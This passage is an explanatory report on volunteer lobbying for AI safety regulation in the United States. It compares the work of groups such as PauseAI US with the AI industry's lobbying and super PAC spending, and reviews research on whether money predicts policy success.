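# Can Volunteer Lobbyists for AI Safety Offset the Technology Industry's Resources?

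## What is volunteer lobbying on AI, and whom do volunteers meet?

In volunteer lobbying, unpaid citizens ask legislators or their staff, usually in a meeting, to support or oppose a policy. In the United States, volunteers who fear that artificial intelligence could do grave harm, including human extinction, visit members of Congress and state legislators to ask for regulation of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. Some ask for a halt to that work. The technology companies employ hundreds of professional lobbyists, either on their own staff or through lobbying firms. Whether volunteers can offset the companies' greater resources depends partly on which staff member they meet and what that person can do about a bill.

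Volunteers' main claim to a legislator's attention is that they are constituents, meaning they live in the district or state the legislator represents. Anyone living in one of the fifty states has three members of Congress, one representative and two senators. The political scientist Anthony Nownes, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20*, divides what lobbyists tell officials into information about a proposal's prospects, its consequences for the public, and its consequences for the official's own career. Constituents with no expertise in a proposal's prospects or public consequences can still tell an official something about the career consequences, because they vote.

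The same people also address Congress through public demonstrations. On 13 April 2026 PauseAI US, an organisation that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, called a demonstration on the west lawn of the Capitol, with a police permit. Its announcement, *PauseAI Capitol Day of Action*, says that volunteers would be meeting their representatives as the crowd gathered. The demonstrators spoke to Congress as a whole and to passers-by, while a volunteer with an appointment met a particular member of staff, who could ask questions and whom the volunteer could write to afterwards.

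Form messages take less effort than either. For example, 135 people had signed Resistbot's *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, an open letter that people sign by text message. All of them made the same six requests, including support for a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

Paid grassroots mobilisation is another category, in which an organisation spends money to get members of the public to write, call or sign. Americans for Responsible Innovation announced in *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* that it and its partners had gathered more than 25,000 petitions against federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. Over 3,000 came from the districts of the three House members who chair the commission. The signers were ordinary voters, but professionals chose the target and ran the campaign.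 Such a campaign is called astroturfing if its sponsor passes it off as spontaneous.

Professionals also do some of the work in volunteer meetings. Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, booked meetings for at least sixty people at PauseCon, the conference the group held in Washington in April 2026. A participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, described in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* joining De Simone at the office of Representative Veronica Escobar of El Paso. They went on behalf of a constituent who could not attend, so it was formally a constituent meeting, even though the people talking were a campaign organiser and a specialist from New Jersey.

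### What disclosure law counts as lobbying

The U.S. Congress passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act in 1995 to make the public aware of "the efforts of paid lobbyists", and the word "paid" settles the volunteers' position. Under the Act a lobbyist is someone who

- works for a client for financial or other compensation,
- makes more than one "lobbying contact", roughly a communication with a member of Congress, congressional staff or a senior executive official about legislation or policy, and
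- spends at least 20 per cent of the time worked for that client on lobbying, over any three-month period.

All three conditions must hold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers on one account. The first talks to officials but spends only 15 per cent of her time on lobbying, while the second spends 25 per cent but contacts no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client. An organisation with its own lobbyists also need not register if its lobbying expenses do not exceed $16,000 a quarter, and a lobbying firm is exempt if its income from the client does not exceed $3,500. An unpaid volunteer fails the first condition and could visit any number of congressional offices without registering. Paid staff of an advocacy group can meet the definition.

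Some AI safety advocates do register as lobbyists. One *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed by Jeffrey H. Starr for the first quarter of the year, covers work on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The report lists fourteen bills by name, federal funding for research on controlling AI, and six lobbyists. All six had held posts in Congress, one as a member for ten years. AI safety therefore has professional lobbyists too, and volunteers are seldom the only people opposing the industry on a bill.

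The Act does not cover lobbying of state governments or "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to contact Congress. No amount of grassroots activity by itself requires anyone to register, as the Congressional Research Service (2007) explained while Congress was considering whether to change the rule. The agency's *Grassroots Lobbying* notes that Congress passed a lobbying reform that year without the change, and in 2015 the agency still described the practice as "generally unregulated". A company can therefore pay for advertisements that tell viewers to call their senators, or a volunteer group can train a thousand callers, without having to register on that account.

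Lobbying totals in the federal register may not be comparable across organisations. Some may report their expenses under the tax code's definitions, which do include grassroots and state lobbying, and the U.S. House of Representatives does not let them subtract those sums.

### Who works in a legislative office

A member of the House may employ up to 18 full-time and four part-time staff, and a senator's staff ranges from fewer than 20 people to more than 60, according to *The Role of Congressional Staff* (2018), a guide from the physicians' society SGIM. Some staff work in Washington and the rest in the district or state.

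The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) draws on 1,377 job advertisements to describe what congressional staff do. The chief of staff is the member's most senior adviser and runs the office. The legislative director leads the policy team and briefs the member. Legislative assistants work under the director and each cover one to nine issues. They draft bills and amendments, write memos and floor statements, and meet constituents and advocacy groups. A legislative correspondent, usually an entry-level employee, answers the mail and takes some meetings. The scheduler keeps the member's calendar and handles invitations. In the member's district, a district director supervises staff who mostly do casework, which means helping people resolve problems with federal agencies.

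A volunteer who asks for a meeting about AI will most likely get a legislative assistant. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, which De Simone wrote for people with no advocacy experience, warns that they are unlikely to meet the legislator. An assistant with nine issues to follow cannot keep up with AI in any depth, so *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* (2026), by the organiser of a local group in Pittsburgh, bases its whole strategy on becoming the person who sends the assistant reliable news.

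The two guides give different advice about where to begin. PauseAI recommends meeting the Washington office, even online, over visiting the district office, because policy staff work in Washington. The Pittsburgh organiser prefers to start in person at the district office, to make a better first impression, and in a senator's case to go on from there to the AI specialist in Washington. PauseAI's advice suits a volunteer with one request about one bill. Starting at the district office is slower, but that may matter little to someone who plans to keep in touch for a year.

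Committee staff are a separate group, and volunteers have less of a claim on them. According to the Senate Employment Office's *Position Descriptions*, these staff plan hearings, find witnesses, draft bills and amendments, and deal with outside interest groups. Those who work on policy generally answer to the committee's chair or its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. So the staff who write much of a bill's text work for two legislators who don't represent most volunteers.

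State legislatures vary far more than the two chambers of Congress do. California's legislators work full-time and have staff in both the capitol and the district, while the 400 members of New Hampshire's House have no personal staff. In many other states a legislator has one aide, shares one, or has help only while the legislature is sitting. Where legislators have little staff, a volunteer has a better chance of talking to one in person. These legislators also have fewer people to check a technical claim, so they rely more on committee staff, the legislature's drafting office and outsiders. Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation started a state operation in September 2026 to identify emerging bills and offer lawmakers policy expertise. The group's president, Brad Carson, said that industry was already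 "investing heavily and moving fast" in the states.

### Where outsiders can affect a bill

Before a bill exists, someone has to persuade a legislator to sponsor it, and whoever supplies a draft then influences everything that follows. After introduction, the sponsor looks for cosponsors, whose names show support but do not advance the bill. The bill then goes to a committee, where the chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on it. Most bills never leave committee. If a bill does, party leaders decide whether the full chamber will vote, members offer further amendments, and the other chamber has to pass the same text. The president, or in a state the governor, can still veto the result. Congress can also act on a subject without a separate bill, by adding money or a short provision to a larger spending or defence bill.

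Any constituent can ask their representative to cosponsor or vote for a bill, make a public statement or press a colleague, but a committee's chair and staff mostly control hearings and the wording of amendments. PauseAI US therefore gave its April volunteers extra requests for members on relevant committees. Volunteers were to ask members of the foreign affairs committees to seek a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty, and members of the commerce committees to seek one on domestic regulation. The participant in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* could make little use of these requests because Republicans controlled the committees and all the representatives in question were Democrats.

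### The volunteers and their requests

PauseAI US is a charity with a small staff. It reports more than 50 volunteer-led local groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers (presumably including meetings with their staff) and over 5,000 calls and emails. The local groups hold events, collect petitions and arrange meetings in their own districts. Some also train newcomers. PauseAI Phoenix's *Grassroots action workshop*, for example, offered training to residents of that city. PauseCon added a lobbying workshop, scripts and appointments.

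Other volunteers work on their own. One Pittsburgh resident started the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition in February 2026 and spends two to six hours of spare time on it each week. The coalition recruits organisations rather than individuals, and its early members included the local League of Women Voters and the musicians' union. The founder expected to need at least fifteen members before an office would take the coalition seriously, but found that far fewer were enough.

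Professional groups support the volunteers. The staff of ControlAI, which seeks a worldwide ban on superintelligence, brief members of Congress and their aides. The group also runs local "Citizens Chapters" and has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. In *How to Help*, ControlAI supplies a policy brief to supporters who contact officials and offers to take over the discussion of concrete legislation if an official shows interest.

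Volunteers' requests range from very large to fairly modest. PauseAI US told people at its April conference to start by asking members of Congress to support a global treaty halting frontier AI development and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. The fallback was to ask them to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would set up federal testing of advanced AI systems. The bill had been stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee for some time. Some participants considered it serious regulation, while others considered it a "messaging bill", introduced to make a point. In Pittsburgh, volunteers asked for a treaty and a non-binding resolution declaring that the United States should work towards one.

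The treaty is an odd thing to ask of a House office, because the House has no vote on ratification. Presidents negotiate treaties, and the Senate consents to them by a two-thirds vote. A representative who supports the treaty can make a speech, sign a letter or back a resolution. Partly for this reason, Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, advised the conference to say "multilateral agreement" instead. PauseAI US does not expect to be judged on the treaty alone, and believes most of its effect will come from shifting the "Overton window", the range of policies considered acceptable to discuss, so that milder safety measures become easier to pass. This aim is coherent, but success is hard to measure because almost any later AI law could count as evidence of it.

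### The half-hour meeting

A standard meeting lasts about thirty minutes. In PauseAI's sample agenda, the first five minutes are for introductions. The volunteers then spend ten minutes explaining the problem as a story that covers what has changed in AI, why experts worry, how it affects the speaker personally (the example is a parent frightened for a child's future), and what lawmakers could do. They spend the next five minutes on their request, such as asking whether the representative will cosponsor a particular bill. In the last ten, they ask the staffer about the member's priorities and what else is moving in Congress.

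*Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a one-page guide that the volunteer Torres made from ControlAI and PauseAI materials, divides the time differently. It allots two minutes to thanks, five to who is concerned (with a list of prominent signatories to show the staffer), seven to how AI works, eight to solutions, and eight to questions and the request. Torres advises volunteers to lead with the experts rather than their own claims, whereas PauseAI's agenda puts the constituent's own story near the centre. This difference matters more than the timing, because a staffer can find the list of signatories online but can learn what a resident fears only from a resident.

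Both guides tell volunteers to make a specific request, and PauseAI suggests leaving a two-page summary. Staffers rarely answer on the spot because an assistant cannot commit the member, so they usually promise to get back to the volunteers. PauseAI therefore tells volunteers to send thanks and repeat the request the same day, write again after two weeks, and ask for another meeting after four or more weeks.

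## How much more does the technology industry spend?

Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent more than $43 million lobbying the federal government in the first half of 2026. Meta spent the most, as it had in 2025, when it spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Amazon spent $17.89 million in 2025, and Alphabet spent $13.10 million.

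The table gives spending for 2026 in millions of dollars. Most of the figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Alphabet's come from Munis' *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026) and from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a bipartisan political reform group.

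| Company | January–March | April–June | First half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Microsoft | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Rounding explains the small mismatch in Anthropic's row. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent $1.25 million in the second quarter. Alphabet's figure depends on how it is counted, because its subsidiaries file separately. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report, puts Google's half-year spending at about $6.5 million.

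Companies filed their third-quarter reports in October. Meta again spent the most, $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The quarterly rise implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' sums in the other reports add up to only $4.4 million, so POGO probably counts payments that the others leave out. This makes its growth rates more useful than its total.

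The two AI developers still spend far less than Meta, but they started from almost nothing. In 2022, neither company had a federal lobbyist, and neither did Nvidia. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much a year later.

Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86. In the second quarter, Issue One counted 324 lobbyists for the six companies, including 111 for Alphabet. That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress. In each quarter, about thirty of the lobbyists worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

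### What the totals overstate and omit

Most of this lobbying did not concern AI safety. In the second quarter Meta lobbied on online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure as well as AI transparency, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the first quarter Microsoft lobbied on issues including tax, digital trade and software patents. Companies do not have to divide their expenses by issue, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of its $13.1 million was spent on AI, let alone on safety rules.

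Even the specialist AI companies lobby on many issues besides AI safety. OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cloud computing and cybersecurity. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models in classified settings, and the Commerce Department later imposed export controls on it. Its lobbyists raised military procurement and export controls with officials. Some of the growth in Anthropic's spending therefore went toward protecting its own business from the government, and would probably have happened without any AI safety bill.

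Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. In the fourth quarter they earned $37.2 million, 38 per cent more than a year earlier. Bloomberg Government searched the firms' disclosure reports for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "self-driving", then added up the income on the reports that matched. If a firm lobbied for one client on both AI and tax, the total may include the whole fee.

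That estimate also includes spending by AI's opponents, so it doesn't measure the industry's side alone. One opponent, the Recording Industry Association of America, wants copyright protection against AI companies and paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Another, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Bloomberg Government left out the reports that companies file for themselves, so the total omits Meta's and Google's in-house lobbyists. Adding the total to the company figures would count some spending twice, because a company's own filing normally includes what it pays outside firms.

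Several other kinds of spending appear in neither set of figures, or only in part:

- Trade associations lobby on behalf of their members. Issue One includes two of them, TechNet and NetChoice, in its wider total of $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, a total that appears to leave out Amazon. The Data Center Coalition files separately and spent $420,000 in the first quarter, up from $123,000 a year before.
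- Investors have their own lobbyists. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid outside firms $1 million in 2025, more than three times what it paid in 2024.
- Some advisers do not register. Forbes Tate Partners, a large lobbying firm, helps the defence company TurbineOne with its message on AI, but is not registered to lobby for it and so does not disclose the fee.
- Federal totals exclude lobbying of state governments, where much AI legislation begins. They generally exclude advertising and grants for research as well.

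The totals thus overstate what the industry spends on lobbying about AI safety rules and understate its total political effort. The overstatement is probably the larger error for Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, which had big lobbying operations before AI became a major issue in Congress. The understatement may matter more for a young company such as OpenAI, whose president gives far more to political committees than the company spends on lobbyists.

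### Election money

AI companies, their executives and their investors had given over $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these groups were super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Others were nonprofits that do not disclose their donors. The total includes money from donors who disagree about regulation, so it does not represent one side's budget.

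Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that would override state AI laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million together. The network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

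A rival network, Public First, started a few months later. It wants stronger safeguards and also supports candidates of both parties. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on election work. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that the nonprofit nevertheless passed $3 million to a PAC supporting a candidate in New York. Both can be true if the $3 million came from other donors, though a large gift for other work frees those donors' money for elections.

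Meta concentrated on the states. It pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two committees, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, according to Issue One (2025). *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes state spending by super PACs on both sides of the debate, including the safety side.

In federal races, advocates of regulation spent more than groups friendly to the industry. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million coming from industry-friendly groups and $44.4 million from their opponents. The $44.4 million includes what Gage calls "AI populist" groups, which attack the political power of AI companies and receive money from teachers' unions, Democratic donors and some AI workers. The exact sums vary by tracker, and Stan cites one with a total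 of $79 million across 68 seats.

#### The primaries

The two large networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and $21.3 million of that was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law, was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together, these figures are slightly higher than Sledge's total for the race.

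Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. The side that spent less nominally got the result it wanted, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had kept a particular law's author out of Congress without getting an opponent of regulation elected instead. It may still have shown other legislators that writing such a law can hurt them politically.

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats its candidates were almost certain to win. It followed the model of the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which supports many safe candidates and so reports a high success rate. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74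 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The advertisements are another reason not to treat a win as a vote on AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting back against MAGA, President Trump's political movement, and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Voters who responded to either message were not expressing a view on AI regulation.

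#### The results in November

Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general election races that Gage counts. The largest was the South Carolina Senate race, where press reports put its spending on the Republican, Darline Graham, at $4.8 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future also supported Republicans who lost House races in Montana and North Carolina. Its successes included the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in Florida, who defeated a Republican supported by Public First.

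Public First's results split mostly by party. The Democratic House candidates it supported won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California. Republicans it supported lost in Texas, Alabama and Florida, but Republican Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. The populist groups reported the best record, saying that all eleven of their targets lost. That total counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because two groups opposed him.

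Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election. Anyone who picked the Democrat in every race would have predicted nearly all these results, including Leading the Future's defeats and the split in Public First's record. The results are therefore poor evidence that either network's money changed how people voted. They do show that a large fund could not protect the Republicans it backed from a national swing.

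Sources disagree somewhat about how much AI itself mattered. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, since voters may care a lot about data centres and still choose the party they would have chosen anyway. The local measures are clearer evidence of opinion because people voted on data centres directly, and they voted against them in 40 of 41 measures.

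Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of industry super PACs after November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it will be active in 2028, so it can still threaten a legislator whose next race is close.

### The safety side's money

Some of the money in the 2026 elections is on the side of regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is more than Meta spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025, and over eleven times what Anthropic spent on lobbyists in the first half of 2026.

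AI companies take opposite sides on some bills. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill that would exempt frontier AI developers from liability for certain disasters, such as one that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. Anthropic supported another bill that would require developers to publish safety plans and set up a system for reporting incidents, Munis reported. Counting all of the industry's lobbyists as opponents of safety legislation would misstate the balance of lobbying on bills like these.

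Some critics think Anthropic's position is self-interested. The former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told Earle that regulation benefits a company "because it hinders your competitors". Rules that are costly to follow do favour firms that can afford them, and Anthropic could sincerely want a safety law that also helped its business. Anthropic's motive matters less to a volunteer trying to get a bill passed than whether its lobbyists still support the bill after the committee amends it.

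Anthropic's money also can't be counted as the volunteers'. PauseAI US asks for a treaty that would halt Anthropic's work, while Public First wants binding rules for companies that continue building frontier AI. Public First's spending might make it easier for volunteers to win support for their fallback request, federal testing of advanced systems, but it is unlikely to help much with the treaty.

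Professional safety groups fall somewhere between the two. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, also speaks for Public First. Wealthy individuals contribute to the wider movement too. Gage lists Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, as a backer of one of Public First's allies. A legislator may therefore hear similar arguments from an unpaid constituent and from a group with wealthy backers, and may reasonably wonder how independent they are of each other.

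PauseAI US and the other volunteer organisations are much smaller. Even the lobbying report on uncontrolled superintelligence listed only six people, compared with Alphabet's 88 in the same quarter. Exact budgets are harder to compare because American charities disclose their finances in annual tax returns rather than quarterly. For a charity that uses the calendar year, the 2026 return is due in May 2027.

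If only a tenth of the seven companies' lobbying spending in the first half of 2026 concerned AI safety rules, they would still have spent about $24,000 a day lobbying on those rules, more than the $16,000 an advocacy group can spend in a whole quarter without registering.

### Could volunteers match the lobbyists' hours?

Volunteers mainly contribute time, so hours may seem a fairer basis for comparison than dollars. If each of the 307 lobbyists worked 2,000 hours a year, the total would be 614,000 hours. Matching that would take about 2,950 volunteers, each giving four hours a week, or 208 hours a year.

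Four hours a week is realistic for a committed organiser such as the founder of the Pittsburgh coalition, but finding 2,950 such people would be harder. Each of PauseAI US's roughly fifty local groups would need nearly sixty of them, about as many people as had appointments in Congress during the organisation's April conference. The average would be about seven per congressional district, which sounds more attainable, although volunteers are not spread evenly across districts.

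The estimate of the lobbyists' hours is almost certainly too high. Lobbying need only take up 20 per cent of a person's time working for a client to meet the legal threshold, and about thirty of the 307 lobbyists worked for firms that shared them between at least two of the companies. If the average were 400 hours a year instead of 2,000, the total would fall to 122,800 hours, and about 590 volunteers could match it. Counting only the hours spent on AI would reduce the total further. However, the estimate also leaves out lawyers, researchers and publicists who can support a lobbying campaign without being lobbyists under the Act, which makes it too low.

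Meetings take up very little of anyone's time. If each lasted half an hour, PauseAI US's 194 meetings with lawmakers would total 97 hours, or 291 volunteer hours if three people attended each one. A volunteer spends the rest of their four hours reading, recruiting, travelling and writing emails. Lobbyists have to prepare too, but they already know many of the people and procedures that a new volunteer has to learn.

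Even an accurate count of hours would be a poor measure of influence. A legislative assistant has limited time for AI, and a fifth meeting about the same request probably adds less than the first. Timing also matters, because an hour with committee staff while they are rewriting a clause can do more to change the law than a hundred hours of meetings after the vote. A professional can be available on a weekday at short notice, which is difficult for a volunteer with a job.

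Some influence takes hardly any lobbying hours. Issue One notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, sit on a White House advisory council on AI. No number of volunteer shifts would produce an equivalent seat. Volunteers do have a vote in the district, which a company cannot get by hiring more lobbyists. The 307 lobbyists also include Anthropic's, so on a bill that Anthropic supports, some of the hours that volunteers are supposed to match would be on their side.

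## Does the side with more money usually win?

In the most extensive study of American lobbying, the side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 per cent of the issues where the two sides could be compared directly. The study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), followed 98 federal policy issues for four years. Its result is somewhat encouraging for volunteers who face an industry with hundreds of lobbyists, but the study is too small to rule out a moderate advantage for money, and having more members helped a side no more than having more money did.

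### How the authors chose the issues and scored success

Researchers who study lobbying have often picked famous disputes, or bills that reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Such cases are not representative of lobbyists' work, so the study used a random sample. It drew organisations from the lobbying disclosure reports for 1996, in which 5,907 organisations had mentioned issues 49,518 times. The draw was weighted by the number of issues each organisation had reported, so one with 56 issues was 56 times as likely to be chosen as one with a single issue. Interviewers then asked a lobbyist at each chosen organisation to name the federal issue he or she had worked on most recently.

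A company with 100 issues was therefore far more likely to enter the sample than a small charity, but each of its issues had only a one-in-100 chance of being the one its lobbyist named. These effects cancelled out, so an issue's chance of selection depended on how many organisations were working on it, not on how large they were.

Of the 173 lobbyists contacted for the study, 98 agreed to an interview and supplied an issue. The issues ranged from major ones, such as permanent normal trade relations with China, to obscure ones, such as the difference between a "boat" and a "ship" in workers' compensation rules. Twelve issues had no newspaper coverage, and more than 70 per cent had no television coverage. AI regulation gets far more attention than most of these issues did, but that may not matter much, because the correlation between attention and policy change was close to zero.

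Each lobbyist named the other main participants, and the researchers then interviewed leading figures on the other sides. They completed 315 interviews between 1999 and 2002. They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one side, whether or not they worked together. The 98 issues had 214 sides and 2,221 major participants, about 41 per cent of whom were government officials.

Baumgartner and colleagues collected public records of each organisation's lobbying spending, campaign contributions, membership and assets, and counted how many of its lobbyists had recently left government. Over six months, the average business corporation spent about $1,048,000 on lobbying, while the average citizen group (an advocacy organisation whose members join for a cause, not because of their work) spent about $178,000. Citizen groups were only about 14 per cent of registered lobbying organisations,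 but they made up 26 per cent of the organisations that played a major part in the 98 issues.

The spending figures cover all of an organisation's lobbying because the law, then as now, did not require anyone to divide expenses by issue. A company could therefore count as a big spender on an issue on which it spent almost nothing. Errors of this kind usually make a correlation look weaker than it is.

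The researchers gave a side 2 points if it got what it wanted, 1 if it got part of it and 0 if it got nothing. A side that defended existing law scored 2 if nothing changed. They also used an index from 0 to 12, which added up success on six kinds of goal, such as changing the federal budget or creating a new law. They scored each issue at the end of the two-year Congress in which they first heard about it, and again at the end of the next. After four years, policy had changed significantly on 27 issues, modestly on 13 and not at all on 58. A side could score 2 without influencing anybody, so the scores measure success rather than influence.

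### Did resources predict success?

For single organisations, the correlations between resources and success ranged from −0.04 to 0.08 in the book's manuscript of July 2008, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that two things show no tendency to rise or fall together. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier version of the analysis, reported a slightly wider range, from −0.09 to 0.08. Even the strongest of these correlations would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in success.

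The −0.09 was for membership, meaning that organisations with more members did slightly worse. In the manuscript this figure shrinks to −0.04 at most, which is practically nothing. Volunteer groups offer legislators large memberships instead of money, so this finding matters to them as much as the one about spending. But it doesn't cover everything volunteers do, because it is based on how many members organisations had, not on how often those members visited congressional offices.

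Companies with more assets were slightly more successful, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.08. Businesses of any size did slightly better than other organisations, as did organisations whose lobbyists had recently worked in government. These advantages are less certain than the reported statistical significance suggests, because all organisations on the same side share one result. The 1,242 organisations in the calculation therefore provide far fewer independent results.

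The results are similar when business and its opponents compete directly. Business won nine of the eleven issues on which it faced labour unions. When business interests alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, they won nine issues and lost seven.

Baumgartner and colleagues then added up the resources of everyone on a side. The correlation between a side's total and its success ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 for lobbying spending, from −0.04 to 0.09 for campaign contributions, and from 0.06 to 0.13 for business assets. None was statistically significant, but with 191 sides a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. Nearly all the correlations for money were positive, which fits a weak relationship better than none. An index of ten resources had a correlation of 0.08 with success. In the book's synopsis, Baumgartner and colleagues say that resources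 explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

The most direct test compares the sides on the same issue. It leaves out 17 issues without active conflict, eight that ended the same way for every side, and eight on which interest groups faced only government officials. For the remaining 65 or so, it measures how often the side with more of a given resource got its preferred outcome. The percentages are the same in the manuscript and the 2007 paper. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the range of true percentages consistent with each result at the 95 per cent confidence level.

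| Resource | Side with more of it won | Issues compared | Consistent with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee leaders and senior agency officials as allies | 56% | 55 | 43–69% |
| Lobbyists who had recently left government | 55% | 40 | 40–70% |
| Finances of associations | 55% | 64 | 43–67% |
| Membership | 53% | 64 | 41–65% |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 64 | 40–64% |
| Finances of businesses | 48% | 37 | 32–64% |
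| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 | 35–59% |
| Party leaders and White House officials as allies | 45% | 31 | 27–63% |

### What a 50 per cent result can rule out

Baumgartner and colleagues wrote that if money bought influence, the split should be "more like 80/20, or at least 60/40". Their results rule out 80/20 but not 60/40 for lobbying spending, because with 64 issues a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The range stops just below 60 per cent only for campaign contributions.

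If the richer side really won 60 per cent of the time, a sample of 64 issues would show a statistically significant advantage only about one time in three. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 190 comparable issues, three times as many as the study covered. An advantage of that size would be valuable to a company that lobbies on dozens of bills a year, but volunteers would still have a reasonable chance on any one of them.

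Fifty per cent can also be too high a benchmark for chance when an issue has more than two sides. Of the 98 issues, 16 had one side, 60 had two and 22 had three or more. If three sides want incompatible things and one of them gets its way, a side picked at random wins a third of the time, so a richer side that won half the time would be doing better than chance.

The study's interviews ended in 2002, years before super PACs existed. The campaign contributions it covered were donations from ordinary political action committees, which are subject to limits, and "soft money" given to the parties. Its result for contributions therefore can't show whether a fund the size of Leading the Future's, the AI industry's largest, changes how legislators behave.

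### Disputes in which money was not enough

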